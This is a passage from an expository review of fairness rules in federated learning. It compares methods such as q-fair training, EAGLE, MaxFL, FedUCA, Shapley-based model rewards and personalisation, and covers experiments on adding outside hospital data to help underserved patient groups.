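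Agnostic federated learning is designed to maximize performance for the worst-off participant, but the compromise did this better on the two small datasets used to compare them. One dataset contained photographs of clothing, and each type of garment counted as a participant. The model trained for the best average was 66.0 percent accurate on shirts, the hardest type, and 85.9 percent accurate on T-shirts. Agnostic federated learning reached 71.4 percent on shirts and 82.1 percent on T-shirts, while the compromise with a high q reached 74.7 and 78.7 percent.

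The same value of q can have different effects on different datasets. Li and colleagues used 5 for the vehicle data and 0.001 for Shakespeare, so participants who agreed on a value in advance would not know how it would affect fairness. The paper suggests training several models with different values of q and choosing among them using validation data. Each device could even choose its own model, but then the participants would no longer share one.

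### Equal error and equal gaps

An equal-error rule requires the variance of F₁, …, F_K to be zero, or below some limit. Such a rule makes sense in medicine, where patients should not get worse predictions because of which hospital they attend.

In the two-group example, equal error requires w = 0.5, and both groups then do worse than under any other shared estimate in the table. Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down. *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Erraji, Perrot and Bellet, 2026) shows why it is hard to avoid. If one participant's cases are so noisy that even the best possible model has a loss of 0.6 on them, exact equality forces everyone else's loss up to at least 0.6.

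Participants can also get similar accuracies from a model that works for almost nobody. *CRAFT* (2026), which proposes a different way of combining updates, reports a test of federated averaging on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. The participants' accuracies were close together, but only because most were near zero.

Erraji and colleagues propose equalising gaps instead. A participant's gap is F_k − F_k*, where F_k* is the lowest loss it could reach with a model trained only on its own data. Their method, EAGLE, adds a penalty to the average loss: a constant λ times the variance of the gaps. In each round, participant k's weight is

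1 + (4λ/(K − 1)) × (the sum of the differences between k's gap and each other participant's gap).

This weight can be negative. With two participants, λ = 1 and gaps of 0 and 0.5, the better-served participant has a weight of −1, so training directly makes the model worse for that participant.

An experiment tested this on handwritten characters split very unevenly among ten participants. With λ = 1, the largest gap fell from 0.106 under federated averaging to 0.073, and accuracy fell from 69.2 to 68.7 percent. With λ = 5, the largest gap rose to 0.203 and accuracy fell to 65.0 percent. The largest gap varied between runs by more than these differences, so the improvement at λ = 1 is only weak evidence for the method.

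On a digit dataset with some ambiguous images, a small λ did slightly better than federated averaging. At λ = 3 the gaps were nearly equal, but every participant did worse than with its local model. Erraji and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen λ can also level down.

Requiring equal gaps suits participants whose cases differ in difficulty, but works less well when they differ in how much data they have. In the two-group example with w = 0.1, sharing reduces the small group's error by 0.24 and the large group's by 0.003. Only lowering w would bring these gains closer together, and even ignoring the small group's data completely would not make them equal. If the organiser measured gaps from the error that unlimited data would allow, which is zero for both groups, the rule would become the equal-error rule.

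Erraji and colleagues also describe desert fairness, a related rule by Carey and Wu (2025) under which performance should be proportional to each participant's best local loss. It requires the same baseline, which is hardest to estimate for participants with little data.

### Nobody worse off than alone

In the same notation, individual rationality requires F_k(shared) ≤ F_k(local) for every k. The strongest reason for it is that participation is voluntary.

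This condition limits the choice of model but doesn't determine it. In the two-group example, any w above 0 and up to 0.179 leaves neither group worse off. An organiser can therefore add another rule, such as choosing the w in that range that works best for the worst-served group. When the groups' averages are 1 apart, the large group needs a w of at most 0.05 and the small group needs at least 0.55, so no shared estimate meets the condition for both.

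In Yashwanth and colleagues' method, the organiser tells each participant the weight it had in the last round. Each participant then reports how useful the model is to it and the minimum usefulness it would accept, and the organiser looks for weights that meet everyone's minimum.

The timing of the comparison also matters. *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning* (2026) considers the condition in every round of training instead of only at the end. Participants can do worse than with local training for hundreds of rounds before the shared model becomes useful. The paper proves that strictly capping what each participant contributes per round, to keep its shortfall small, very probably drives all contributions to zero. It therefore adds a grace period at the start, after which participants met the condition in nearly all rounds if their data were not too different. When the data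 differed severely, meeting the condition reduced accuracy somewhat.

### Changing how training combines updates

The rules described so far change the weights in an average. *FedPCD* (2026) lists this as one of three main approaches to fairness between participants. The other two are resolving conflicts between participants' updates and treating each participant's loss as a separate objective.

Conflicts arise because the average update can increase some participants' loss. According to *FedPCD*, *CRAFT* looks for an update that is close to a chosen reference direction and positively aligned with the update of every participant in the round. On the FEMNIST handwriting data, the best-served tenth of participants did 4.2 percent better than with the next-best method, and the worst-served tenth did 16.2 percent better. Helping the worst served did not hurt the best served here, whereas it did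 in Li and colleagues' Shakespeare test. The method can't work when two participants need exactly opposite changes, and it does not directly protect participants who are absent from a round.

Starting from a large pretrained model doesn't necessarily help the worst-served participant. *When More Parameters Hurt* (2026) reports that when data are extremely uneven, such models can widen the gap between average accuracy and the worst-served participant's accuracy. But its experiments used only one random seed, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

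Personalisation can also increase inequality. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) warns that models may adapt to the way most users write their prompts, leaving other users with worse results. It uses the term "fairness collapse" for cases where joint training makes the spread in performance much larger than before, and larger than real differences between participants would justify. Applying the term therefore requires a judgement about how much difference is justified.

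### How unequal errors become without a rule

In *Fairness in model-sharing games*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2023) use their earlier model of hospitals estimating averages to work out how unequal errors can get when the organiser enforces no fairness rule. They consider two fairness standards and give a reason for each.

A hospital may have few records because of discrimination or a lack of resources. This is a reason for egalitarian fairness, which requires hospitals' errors to be as similar as possible. But if two hospitals have similar resources and one has spent much more of its budget on collecting data, giving both the same error would not reward that effort. Proportional fairness requires a hospital with c times the data to have 1/c times the error.

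For the egalitarian standard, Donahue and Kleinberg prove that if the largest participant has c times as many samples as the threshold μ/σ², the ratio of noise to heterogeneity, no participant's error is more than 2c + 1 times another's. The worst case is a pair in which one participant contributes almost no data. The larger participant, with n samples, has an error of about μ/n, and the smaller one has that same error plus a bias of 2σ², the expected squared distance between two true averages. Dividing the smaller participant's error by the larger one's gives 1 + 2σ²n/μ, which equals 2c + 1 because n = cμ/σ².

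The bound holds both for a shared model weighted by samples and when every participant chooses its own best weights. If no participant is above the threshold, the ratio is at most 3. In the two-group example, a distance of 0.2 corresponds to σ² = 0.02 and a threshold of 150 samples, so the bound is 2.2. The actual ratio at w = 0.1 is 2.05.

The results for proportional fairness depend on the type of model. In the paper's example, a participant with 6 samples shares a model with a larger one (μ = 10 and σ² = 1):

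| Large participant's samples | Small one's error (alone: 1.67) | Large one's error | Large one's error alone | Ratio of errors | Ratio of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.57 | 0.491 | 0.500 | 3.19 | 3.33 |
| 30 | 1.67 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 40 | 1.73 | 0.251 | 0.250 | 6.89 | 6.67 |

In the last row, the small participant's error is more than proportional, and both participants would do better alone. Donahue and Kleinberg prove more generally that if a small member of a coalition with one shared model has a more than proportional error, at least one member would gain by leaving. With the best personalised weights, small participants' errors are never more than proportional.

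An organiser can use this as a warning sign, but its absence proves little. In the earlier example of three participants with 25 samples each, the shared model satisfies both standards perfectly even though it doubles everyone's error.

### Better models for those who contribute more

Proportional fairness only describes errors until an organiser deliberately gives participants different models. In *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020) do this, using models instead of money as rewards. They value data by information gain, which is how much the data reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. They avoid scoring models on a common test set because participants may not agree on one. For example, one hospital may care most about predictions for women and another about those for young patients.

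A participant's contribution is its Shapley value, φ_i, which is the average value it adds when participants join one at a time, taken over all possible orders. In the paper's example, participant 1's data are worth 7, participant 2's are worth 5, and together they are worth 8. Participant 1 adds 7 if it joins first and 3 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 5. The same calculation gives participant 2 a value of 3.

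Participant i then receives a model worth

(φ_i/φ*)^ρ × v_N,

where φ* is the largest Shapley value, v_N is the value of everyone's data together, and ρ is between 0 and 1. At ρ = 1 rewards are strictly proportional. Participant 1 gets a model worth 8 and participant 2 gets one worth 4.8, which is less than the 5 it had already. Lowering ρ to 0.92 or less solves this problem, and at ρ = 0 everyone gets the full model.

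The organiser produces a weaker model by adding noise to the other participants' outcomes while leaving the recipient's own data intact. The recipient therefore can't improve the model by retraining on its own records, as it could under the scheme by Huang and colleagues.

#### The objection from those with little data

The scheme gives the least to participants whose data add the least, often those with the fewest records. Suppose the groups with 90 and 10 samples had the same true average, and the organiser's initial uncertainty about it had a variance of 1. At ρ = 0.5, the large group would get a model worth all 100 samples and the small group one worth about 17. At ρ = 1, the small group's model would be worth about 5 samples, half of what it contributed.

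Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, object to rewards of this kind after reviewing 121 papers on bias and fairness. They argue that a participant may contribute little because it faces structural barriers, and that in medicine a worse model harms patients rather than the institution. In their view, stopping free-riders protects the system and should not be called fairness. Only one of the 26 papers they found on contribution-based fairness ran experiments on data relevant to its stated application.

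One reply is that a participant with little data can still contribute a lot. Sim and colleagues point out that a few records can have a high Shapley value if nobody else has similar ones. An organiser who values each dataset separately ignores this. In an example from *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026), a source whose 250 records all duplicated another source's scored 0.135 under this approach, slightly higher than the 0.131 for a source with 300 unique records.

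This reply depends on how the organiser measures contributions. Taik and colleagues note that many methods reward improvements in overall performance, which undervalues data from minorities. Information gain avoids some of this problem, but it doesn't measure local performance either. In Sim and colleagues' experiments, models with a higher information gain predicted worse than the participant's own model in around 15 percent of cases on two datasets.

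Other methods still reward participants for contributing more, but make the disadvantage for those who contribute less temporary. In *Incentive-Aware Federated Learning with Training-Time Model Rewards*, Wu, Amiri and colleagues (2024) let each participant average in only a fraction of the others' updates. The fraction is (p_i/p_ceil)^(1 − κ), up to a maximum of 1, where p_i is the participant's contribution, p_ceil is a ceiling set in advance and κ controls how equally the organiser shares updates. A participant whose contribution is a quarter of the ceiling gets a quarter of the updates when κ = 0 and half when κ = 0.5. Each participant also has a fixed chance of receiving a common reference model in each round.

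Wu and colleagues prove that every participant's model eventually reaches the global optimum if contributions do not shrink too quickly. The proof assumes strongly convex losses, and a hospital may have to make decisions long before its model reaches that optimum. Their guarantee that no participant does worse than it would by training alone also assumes that other participants' contributions never make a model worse, which is false when populations differ enough. The global optimum itself may not suit a participant with unusual patients.

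*Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning* (2023) measures the trade-off between rewarding participants for their contributions and treating them equally. On CIFAR-10 with some wrong labels, a moderate setting reduced the spread in final accuracy by about three quarters compared with the setting that rewarded contributions most. The paper's measure of contribution fairness, a correlation, fell only from 0.56 to 0.46. A setting that favoured equality more lowered the correlation to 0.17 but reduced the spread little further.

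An organiser could also reward effort instead of volume. Wu and colleagues allow any measure of contribution, including how often a participant takes part. A small hospital that enrols nearly all its eligible patients could then count as a full contributor. This fits the distinction that Donahue and Kleinberg draw between differences a hospital can control and those it can't. But the organiser would have to know how many eligible patients there are, and a hospital could understate the number. (Claims based on past exploitation or a community's right to control its data don't depend on contribution at all.)

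People who agree that rewards should depend on contribution can still disagree about how to measure it. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) replaces the value added by each participant with a relative measure. It meets the same formal conditions as the scheme by Sim and colleagues but distributes the rewards differently, so those conditions don't determine how much each participant should get.

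*Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing* (2025) proposes better rewards for participants who join early, because they take more risk. This conflicts with the usual requirement that equal data earn equal rewards. It would also disadvantage a hospital that joined late because it needed years to digitise its records.

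## Benchmark experiments on participants who can refuse the shared model

Whether individual rationality matters in practice depends on how often a shared model is worse than a local one. Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) counted such cases among individual participants in *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation*, at a time when most experiments reported only overall accuracy.

The main task was predicting the next word in posts on the discussion site Reddit, with 80,000 users as participants. Each had written between 150 and 500 posts, and the latest tenth of these served as test data. The second task used CIFAR-10, divided among 100 artificial participants. Each participant's mix of categories came from a Dirichlet distribution, the usual way to divide a dataset for such experiments. Lower values of the distribution's concentration parameter make the mixes more uneven.

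They combined the updates in three ways. The first was plain federated averaging. The second added differential privacy, which caps the size of each update and adds random noise to limit how much the finished model can reveal about any one participant. The third took the median of the updates instead of the average, to protect the model against sabotage. The table gives the share of participants whose local model was more accurate than the shared model on their own test data.

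| | Reddit: shared model | Reddit: after adaptation | CIFAR-10: shared model | CIFAR-10: after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 9.2% | 0.04% | 1% | 0% |
| Differential privacy | 21.2% | 1.9% | 11% | 0% |
| Median | 52.2% | 18.7% | 34% | 0% |

Both protections limit the influence of unusual updates, so they hurt the participants whose data differ most from everyone else's. With plain averaging, many of the users for whom the shared model did worse than a local one wrote short, repetitive posts unlike other people's, which a local model could predict easily.

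"Adaptation" covers techniques that a participant can apply to the shared model without anyone else's cooperation. Fine-tuning retrains the whole network or only its top layer. Multi-task learning adds a penalty for changing the parameters that matter most for everyone's data. Distillation penalises predictions that move too far from the shared model's. Fine-tuning only the top layer worked best when the shared model was trained with plain averaging. Multi-task learning did better for users with low accuracy when training used the two protections.

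On Reddit, adaptation added about 2.1 percentage points to the average accuracy of the protected models. That outweighs the 1.4 points lost to differential privacy, but not the 2.8 lost to the median. The counts in the table appear to use whichever technique did best on each participant's test data, which would make them somewhat optimistic.

Yu and colleagues then retrained the Reddit model without the 7,377 users who were worse off under plain averaging. Average accuracy stayed at 20.0 percent, and only 1.3 percent of the remaining users did worse than before. Refusal did almost no harm because the posts of the more than 72,000 remaining users covered most of what the model had to be trained on.

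### Training for the number of satisfied participants

*Maximizing Global Model Appeal in Federated Learning* (Cho, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which participants could leave during training. Each participant k has a threshold ρ_k, the highest loss it will accept. In the experiments, ρ_k was the loss of a local model after 100 training steps. The paper's method, MaxFL, tries to maximise the number of participants for which F_k(w) is below ρ_k.

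A count cannot guide training directly, because a small change to the model usually leaves it unchanged. MaxFL therefore replaces the count with a smooth curve, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 as z increases, and minimises

(1/M)·[σ(F₁(w) − ρ₁) + … + σ(F_M(w) − ρ_M)],

where M is the number of participants. During training, participant k's update then has a weight of σ(1 − σ), evaluated at its own gap F_k − ρ_k. The weight is 0.25 when the gap is zero, 0.10 when the gap is 2 in either direction and 0.007 when it is 5.

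MaxFL therefore concentrates on participants who are close to accepting the model. It gives little weight to those who are already well satisfied or far from satisfied, so a hospital with very unusual patients could have almost no influence. The worst-case rule instead gives the most weight to the least satisfied participants.

Participants could leave or rejoin from round 10 of 200. On photographs of clothing divided among 100 participants, federated averaging reached 43.7 percent accuracy, and 4 percent of participants found the model acceptable. MaxFL reached 70.9 percent accuracy and satisfied 37 percent. On handwritten characters with 500 participants, federated averaging reached 35.2 percent accuracy and satisfied 2 percent, while MaxFL reached 57.3 percent and satisfied 25 percent. The adjustable fairness compromise by Li and colleagues did worst on both datasets, reaching 29.9 and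 16.0 percent accuracy and satisfying practically nobody. Cho and colleagues explain that fairness methods can make the model worse for the participants it suits best, who then have less reason to stay.

The organiser gained much more from MaxFL than the participants did. Cho and colleagues also measured accuracy when newcomers could use either the shared model or their own, depending on which met their requirement. On the clothing data, average accuracy was 98.5 percent with federated averaging and 98.8 percent with MaxFL. Most of these newcomers already had very accurate models of their own, so a poor shared model barely affected their accuracy.

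Participants could try to gain influence by overstating their losses. This mostly fails because MaxFL gives little weight to very large gaps. When 10 percent of participants overstated their losses and sent noisy updates, accuracy on the clothing data fell by only 1.4 points. An honest participant with a very large gap would get just as little weight.

### Asking participants what weight they need

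FedUCA, the method by Yashwanth and colleagues, also changes the weights, but it first asks participants how their accuracy would depend on them. A round works as follows:

1. The organiser sends participant k the shared model and the weight α that k's last update had in it.
2. If the shared model beats k's current local model, k starts training from it. Otherwise k continues from its local model and sends no update.
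3. Knowing α, k can subtract its own contribution from the shared model, which leaves a model made only of the others' updates.
4. It mixes this model with its newly trained one in various proportions, r of its own and 1 − r of the others', and measures the accuracy of each mixture on its held-back data.
5. It fits a curve, −ar² + br + c, to these accuracies and sends the organiser a, b and c, together with the lowest accuracy it would accept.
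6. The organiser looks for weights that add up to one and meet everyone's minimum. If no such weights exist, it makes the sum of the squared shortfalls as small as possible.

The curves usually peak between 0 and 1, because a participant benefits from having some influence and from the others' updates. The organiser uses this shape to build in a safety margin. It computes several sets of weights, requires the average of their predicted accuracies to meet each minimum, and then uses the average of the sets.

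Suppose a participant's accuracy at weight r is 0.60 + 0.8r − r² (an invented example). Weights of 0.1 and 0.5 give accuracies of 0.67 and 0.75, which average 0.71. The average weight, 0.3, gives 0.75, so a participant that needs 0.71 gets 0.04 more than it asked for.

On CIFAR-10, using five sets of weights instead of one raised FedUCA's participation from 29 to 53 percent, but its accuracy only from 63.8 to 66.9 percent.

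The experiments used ten participants for CIFAR-10 and the clothing photographs and twenty for CIFAR-100, and all ran for 100 rounds of training. In every method, Yashwanth and colleagues applied an acceptance test, and the organiser reused the last available update of any participant that refused. The table gives the shared model's accuracy, with the participation rate in brackets where the paper's main comparison reports one.

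| Dataset and split | Federated averaging | Averaging after five compulsory rounds | FedUCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, more uneven | 16.6% (11%) | 47.7% | 66.9% (53%) |
| CIFAR-10, less uneven | 18.3% (9%) | 51.6% | 71.9% (51%) |
| Clothing, more uneven | 53.3% (5%) | 77.6% | 83.2% (53%) |
| Clothing, less uneven | 54.6% (2%) | 75.8% | 83.5% (52%) |
| CIFAR-100, more uneven | 4.1% (2%) | 33.5% | 42.5% (54%) |
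| CIFAR-100, less uneven | 3.6% (1%) | 48.9% | 50.2% (53%) |

Random guessing would give 10 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, so federated averaging hardly learned anything there. The first shared model is an average of very different local models and is often worse than any of them. Participants refuse it, so the organiser gets few new updates and the next shared model is no better.

IncFL, a related method from the group that developed MaxFL, reached 32.4 percent on the first split but did worse than federated averaging on the clothing data. In a test on messages from online newsgroups, FedUCA reached 48.3 percent accuracy with 66 percent participation. No other method in that test got above 23 percent accuracy or 8 percent participation.

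### Judging the model too early

Much of the collapse happens because participants judge the model before it has had time to learn. Making everyone take part for five rounds (the middle column of the table) closed 31 of the 50 points between federated averaging and FedUCA on the first split, and nearly the whole gap on the less uneven CIFAR-100 split. If incompatible interests were the only cause, those five rounds would only have delayed the collapse.

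Yashwanth and colleagues reply that an organiser can compel participation only if it has money or legal authority. A grace period announced in advance, as in *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning*, would need only the participants' agreement. But it might have to last much longer than five rounds. In that paper's experiments with no limit on shortfalls, 79 to 100 percent of participants were still behind local training at round 200 when all their gains and losses up to then were added together. Strict limits on the shortfall from the start made training collapse in 56 of 57 runs.

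FedUCA's remaining lead depends partly on how participants judge the shared model. They use the fitted curve, which makes the model look slightly better than it is because it relies on models from the previous round. When participants tested the shared model itself, participation on the first split fell from 53 to 40 percent and accuracy fell from about 66 to 58 percent. That accuracy is still about ten points above averaging with compulsory rounds.

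In another test, all methods used the same threshold, a mix of local and shared accuracy. FedUCA reached 48.1 percent on the first split, compared with 47.1 percent for averaging with compulsory rounds. On the less uneven split, FedUCA kept a large lead, with 67.0 percent compared with 47.7 percent.

FedUCA also relies on participants to report their minimum honestly. When every participant overstated it by 5 percent, participation fell to 40 percent and accuracy to 63.9 percent. When they overstated it by 10 percent, participation fell to 1.3 percent and the model was no better than guessing. Yashwanth and colleagues argue that participants who reason alike would all exaggerate and lose as a result. But they did not test whether a participant might still gain by exaggerating alone, so the result does not establish that honest reporting is in each participant's interest.

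### Does personalisation remove the conflict?

A participant that can adapt the shared model no longer has to choose between that model and its own. In the Reddit experiment, adaptation removed nearly all the losses under plain averaging. Cho and colleagues found a smaller effect on the clothing data, where five steps of fine-tuning raised the share of newcomers satisfied with federated averaging from 8 to 39 percent.

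*Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning* combines a grace period with a personal final layer for each participant. In a typical later round on a very uneven split of CIFAR-10, 88 percent of participants did at least as well as they would have alone, compared with 14 percent in ordinary training. On an equally uneven split of MNIST, the share was only 43 percent, because some local models were already perfect and joining could not improve on them.

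Fine-tuning has a price that a participant's own test data do not reveal. Hussaini, Theiß and Stein (2025), in *Local Performance vs. Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested each participant's model on its own data and on everyone's. These are their results for CIFAR-10 with 100 participants:

| Participants' data | Model | Accuracy on own data | Accuracy on everyone's data |
|---|---|---|---|
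| Two categories each | Local | 85.7% | 17.0% |
| | Shared | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| | Shared, then fine-tuned | 88.0% | 17.5% |
| Uneven mix of categories | Local | 48.4% | 31.3% |
| | Shared | 62.3% | 62.3% |
| | Shared, then fine-tuned | 64.9% | 49.6% |
| Same mix for everyone | Local | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| | Shared | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| | Shared, then fine-tuned | 58.8% | 59.1% |

When each participant has data from two categories, fine-tuning makes the shared model useful to that participant, but the model loses nearly all its ability on the other categories. When participants have uneven mixes of categories, fine-tuning raises performance on their own data by 2.6 points and lowers it on everyone's by 12.7. When they all have the same mix, fine-tuning lowers performance on both. A hospital could ignore performance on everyone's data if its own patients never change, but not if it may merge with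 another hospital or its catchment area is changing.

The fine-tuned model still does much better than the local model on everyone's data when the mix is uneven. *FedAvg for HAR* reports a similar benefit for activity recognition.

#### Small participants

Participants with little data gain the most from joining. When Hussaini and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 10 participants, federated averaging with fine-tuning beat local training by 8.8 points on participants' own data. With 100 participants, each with a tenth as much data, the advantage was 16.5 points.

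A small participant has little data for fine-tuning, so the model may memorise it. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) proposes training only the final layer first and then the whole network to reduce this overfitting.

Checking whether personalisation has helped also takes data. In *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning*, participants set aside a fifth of their training data to choose between the personal and the shared final layer. Those with fewer than 100 training examples had too few to spare any for this check, so they used the personal layer without it.

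More elaborate methods can fail badly. One that mixes a local and a shared model scored 72.8 percent on participants' own data with 10 participants and 13.5 percent with 100. Hussaini and colleagues took its settings from the original paper without tuning them, so poor settings may explain the drop, though a small participant would have trouble tuning them.

#### Computing cost

*When Is Personalized Federated Learning Worth Its Deployment Cost?* (Yüksel, Yılmazer Metin and Dikbıyık, 2026) compares six depths of personalisation, from using the shared model unchanged to retraining the whole network. It scores each as prediction quality minus λ times cost, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

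The experiments compared each policy with choosing the best depth separately for each participant. On average, using the best single depth for everyone was 6.5 percent worse, using the shared model unchanged was 28 percent worse, and fully personalising for everyone was 409 percent worse.

The last figure depends heavily on the values of λ, which went up to 2. At λ = 1, full retraining would have to raise prediction quality from 0 to 1 to cover its cost. When Yüksel and colleagues ignored cost, one of the three deepest levels was best for 53 percent of participants on a very uneven split of CIFAR-10. At λ = 0.3, the unchanged shared model was best for about half of participants across the datasets. The costs are simulated, and the shared model had only five rounds of training, so the exact shares may not carry over to real projects. A more useful finding is that one well-chosen depth for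 everyone does nearly as well as a separate choice for each participant, although identifying that depth required trying all six.

#### People no participant covers

People whose data no participant holds depend on the shared model, because no participant can fit a model to them. Yashwanth and colleagues applied their acceptance test to three personalised methods on CIFAR-10. Only 1 to 11 percent of participants accepted the shared model, which was 19 to 27 percent accurate. Participants with a good personalised model expect more of the shared one, so they refuse it more often.

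This result depends on the assumption that a participant who refuses to use the shared model also refuses to contribute to it. A participant whose personalised model starts from the shared one has a reason to keep sending updates, even if it would never use the shared model unchanged. The experiment does not examine whether such a participant would keep contributing or free-ride.

Cho and colleagues tested MaxFL on newcomers, and its accuracy on the clothing data was 74.5 percent, compared with 43.1 percent for federated averaging. But they drew the newcomers from the same distribution as the training participants. The result supports using the model for similar people who did not take part, but it is little evidence of how the model would perform on a population missing from the data.

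So personalisation largely resolves the conflict over whether a participant should join, provided the participant has enough data to adapt the model and check the result. It helps participants much less if they have to use the shared model as it is.

### What divided image datasets cannot show about institutions

Dividing the CIFAR-10 photographs by category changes how often each participant sees dogs, but a photograph of a dog has the same correct label for every participant. A good enough shared model could therefore serve all participants almost perfectly. That was not true of the Dutch and Taiwanese oral cancer patients, because the effect of age differed between the two groups. Yu and colleagues calculated each artificial participant's accuracy from the model's accuracy on each category in a common test set, which assumes that a category looks the same for every participant.

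These splits also make local models unusually strong alternatives to the shared model. A local model for a participant with two categories only has to tell those two apart, while the shared model has to choose among ten. This is much of the reason local models scored 85.7 percent when each participant had two categories and only 36.2 percent when everyone had all ten.

Siomos, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Dataset Simulation*, argue that dividing data by category captures only one of the ways real participants differ. They instead used a pretrained network to group images by appearance, without labels. For food photographs divided among five participants, a standard measure of the difference between sets of images was 2.7 for a random split, 16.5 for an uneven split by category and 74.0 for their method. Their groups differ more from one another, but a computer still made them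 from one collection, so they don't include differences in how hospitals record a diagnosis or decide whom to test.

The refusals are artificial too, because Yashwanth and colleagues deliberately divided the data so that participants could train reasonable local models and their decision to join would depend on the method. That is sensible for comparing methods, but the 11 percent participation is not an estimate of how many institutions would stay. Their participants also decide again in every round, based only on accuracy, whereas a hospital may sign an agreement for several years and has to consider staff time, legal duties and the cost of collecting its own data.

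The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) recommends keeping the boundaries between real data owners wherever possible. The Reddit experiment did this by treating each real user as a participant. But Reddit users have no patients to protect and no budget for collecting data, and none of the 80,000 decided whether to take part.

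## Experiments that add outside data to help a sub-population

Researchers have used real hospital records to test a common suggestion for helping patients whom a model serves badly: add data from elsewhere. A hospital can add another hospital's whole dataset, or only its records of patients from the group in question. (The researchers already had all the data, so no hospital had to decide whether to share.)

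As with a shared model, outside records reduce noise but can add bias, and the balance depends partly on how many records the hospital adds. In the earlier invented example, an average over k records has an expected squared error of 10/k, so a hospital with 100 records has an error of 0.10. Suppose it adds records from another hospital whose true average differs from its own by 0.5. With 25 outside records, the noise falls to 0.08 and the bias adds 0.01, so the error is 0.09. With 100 outside records the error is 0.11, and with 900 it is 0.21. Adding only older patients to help a hospital's older patients carries the same risk, because older patients may also differ between hospitals.

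### A second hospital's x-rays

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, trained neural networks to detect diseases in chest x-rays. They treated each of four public datasets as a hospital and used nine yes-or-no labels. They made 108 comparisons, one for each label and ordered pair of hospitals, between a model trained on the first hospital's data and one trained on data from both.

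Both models were tested on the same patients, divided into four groups by hospital and by whether they had the disease. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups, fell in 47 comparisons (43 percent) when the second hospital's data was added. It fell in 51 percent of comparisons in which the training set stayed the same size. These drops are surprising because two of the four test groups came from the added hospital.

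The counts alone are weak evidence of harm, because chance would produce a fall in about half the comparisons even if the second hospital made no difference. The pattern of the falls is more informative. Compton and colleagues attribute the falls to spurious correlations, patterns in the training data that have nothing to do with the disease itself. In MIMIC, a collection from a Boston medical centre, 6.8 percent of images are labelled pneumonia, compared with 1.3 percent in the NIH dataset. When the two are combined, about 92 percent of the pneumonia images come from Boston, compared with 67 percent of the others. A model can therefore reduce its average loss by recognising the hospital and predicting pneumonia more often for Boston images.

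That shortcut helps a model classify sick patients in Boston and healthy patients in the NIH data, but hurts its accuracy on everyone else. In 37 of the 47 comparisons where worst-group accuracy fell, accuracy rose for the patients the shortcut would get right and fell for those it would get wrong. Networks can also easily recognise which hospital an x-ray came from. One network could tell two of the datasets from the other two with 99.6 percent accuracy, using only an eight-by-eight-pixel square from the middle of each x-ray.

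Shortcuts may not be the whole explanation. Data from a hospital with less disease can make a model label fewer patients as ill at every hospital, whether or not it can identify the hospital. Worst-group accuracy was already very low, with a median of 16 percent for pneumonia, so many of these models were heavily biased towards one answer.

Compton and colleagues also tried balancing the two hospitals' data by removing healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until the disease rates matched. In the 47 cases where adding the second hospital had hurt, balancing improved on the unbalanced mix in 45, but only 33 of those 45 balanced mixes beat the single hospital's data alone. In the 61 cases where the second hospital had helped, balancing made results worse in 26, probably because it discards data.

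The study groups patients by hospital and diagnosis, not by age or ethnicity. The worst group could be at either hospital, so the 43 percent is not the share of hospitals where results worsened for their own patients.

### A similarity score for choosing hospitals

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, looked for a way to choose which hospital's data to add. They used the 12 hospitals with more than 2,000 stays each in eICU, a database of intensive-care stays at 208 US hospitals. Their models predicted which patients would die. They measured performance mainly by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to a randomly chosen survivor. Adding hospital 443's records raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 and lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01.

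Their score comes from a second model, which learns to tell one hospital's records from another's. The score is the average probability this model assigns to the correct hospital. A score of about 0.5 means the records look alike, and a score near 1 means they are easy to tell apart.

Across pairs of hospitals, the score correlated at −0.30 with how well a model trained at one hospital worked at the other, so it accounts for about 9 percent of the variation. Simpler measures, such as differences in age, sex or death rates, had no significant correlation, although racial make-up came close (p = 0.05).

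The score was still useful at hospital 199, where adding the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855 and adding the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. The type of model also mattered. At hospital 443, an LSTM (a neural network for sequences) improved slightly even with data from the three least similar hospitals.

Adding data from the three most similar hospitals had mixed results for the worst-served group. The group's accuracy rose from 58.3 to 83.3 percent at hospital 443 but fell from 75 to 50 percent at hospital 199. Shen and colleagues attribute the fall to small samples. The percentages at hospital 443 also suggest a small sample, since they match 7 and then 10 correct predictions out of 12.

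*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) reports that Hospital 199 had 2,529 patients, of whom 42 were Black, 48 were "Other" and 3 were Asian. A test set of 400 would include about seven Black patients and eight "Other" patients. If one of those groups was the worst served, a fall of 25 points amounts to about two patients.

Other papers propose different ways to choose outside data. *CTRL Your Shift* (2025) measures how close two datasets are by the variation that a model leaves unexplained, not by how similar the records look. *Beyond Pooling* (2026) recommends matching records across sites instead of adding whole datasets.

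### Three rules for helping a racial group

Tan and colleagues asked whether any simple rule could predict which additions would help a particular racial group. They used the same 12 hospitals and compared three set-ups:

- **Baseline:** 1,000 training patients and 400 test patients from one hospital.
- **Whole-source addition:** another 1,000 training patients from a different hospital. As a control, they also added 1,000 from the same one.
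- **Subgroup-only addition:** only the other hospital's patients from one racial group, up to 1,000 but usually far fewer.

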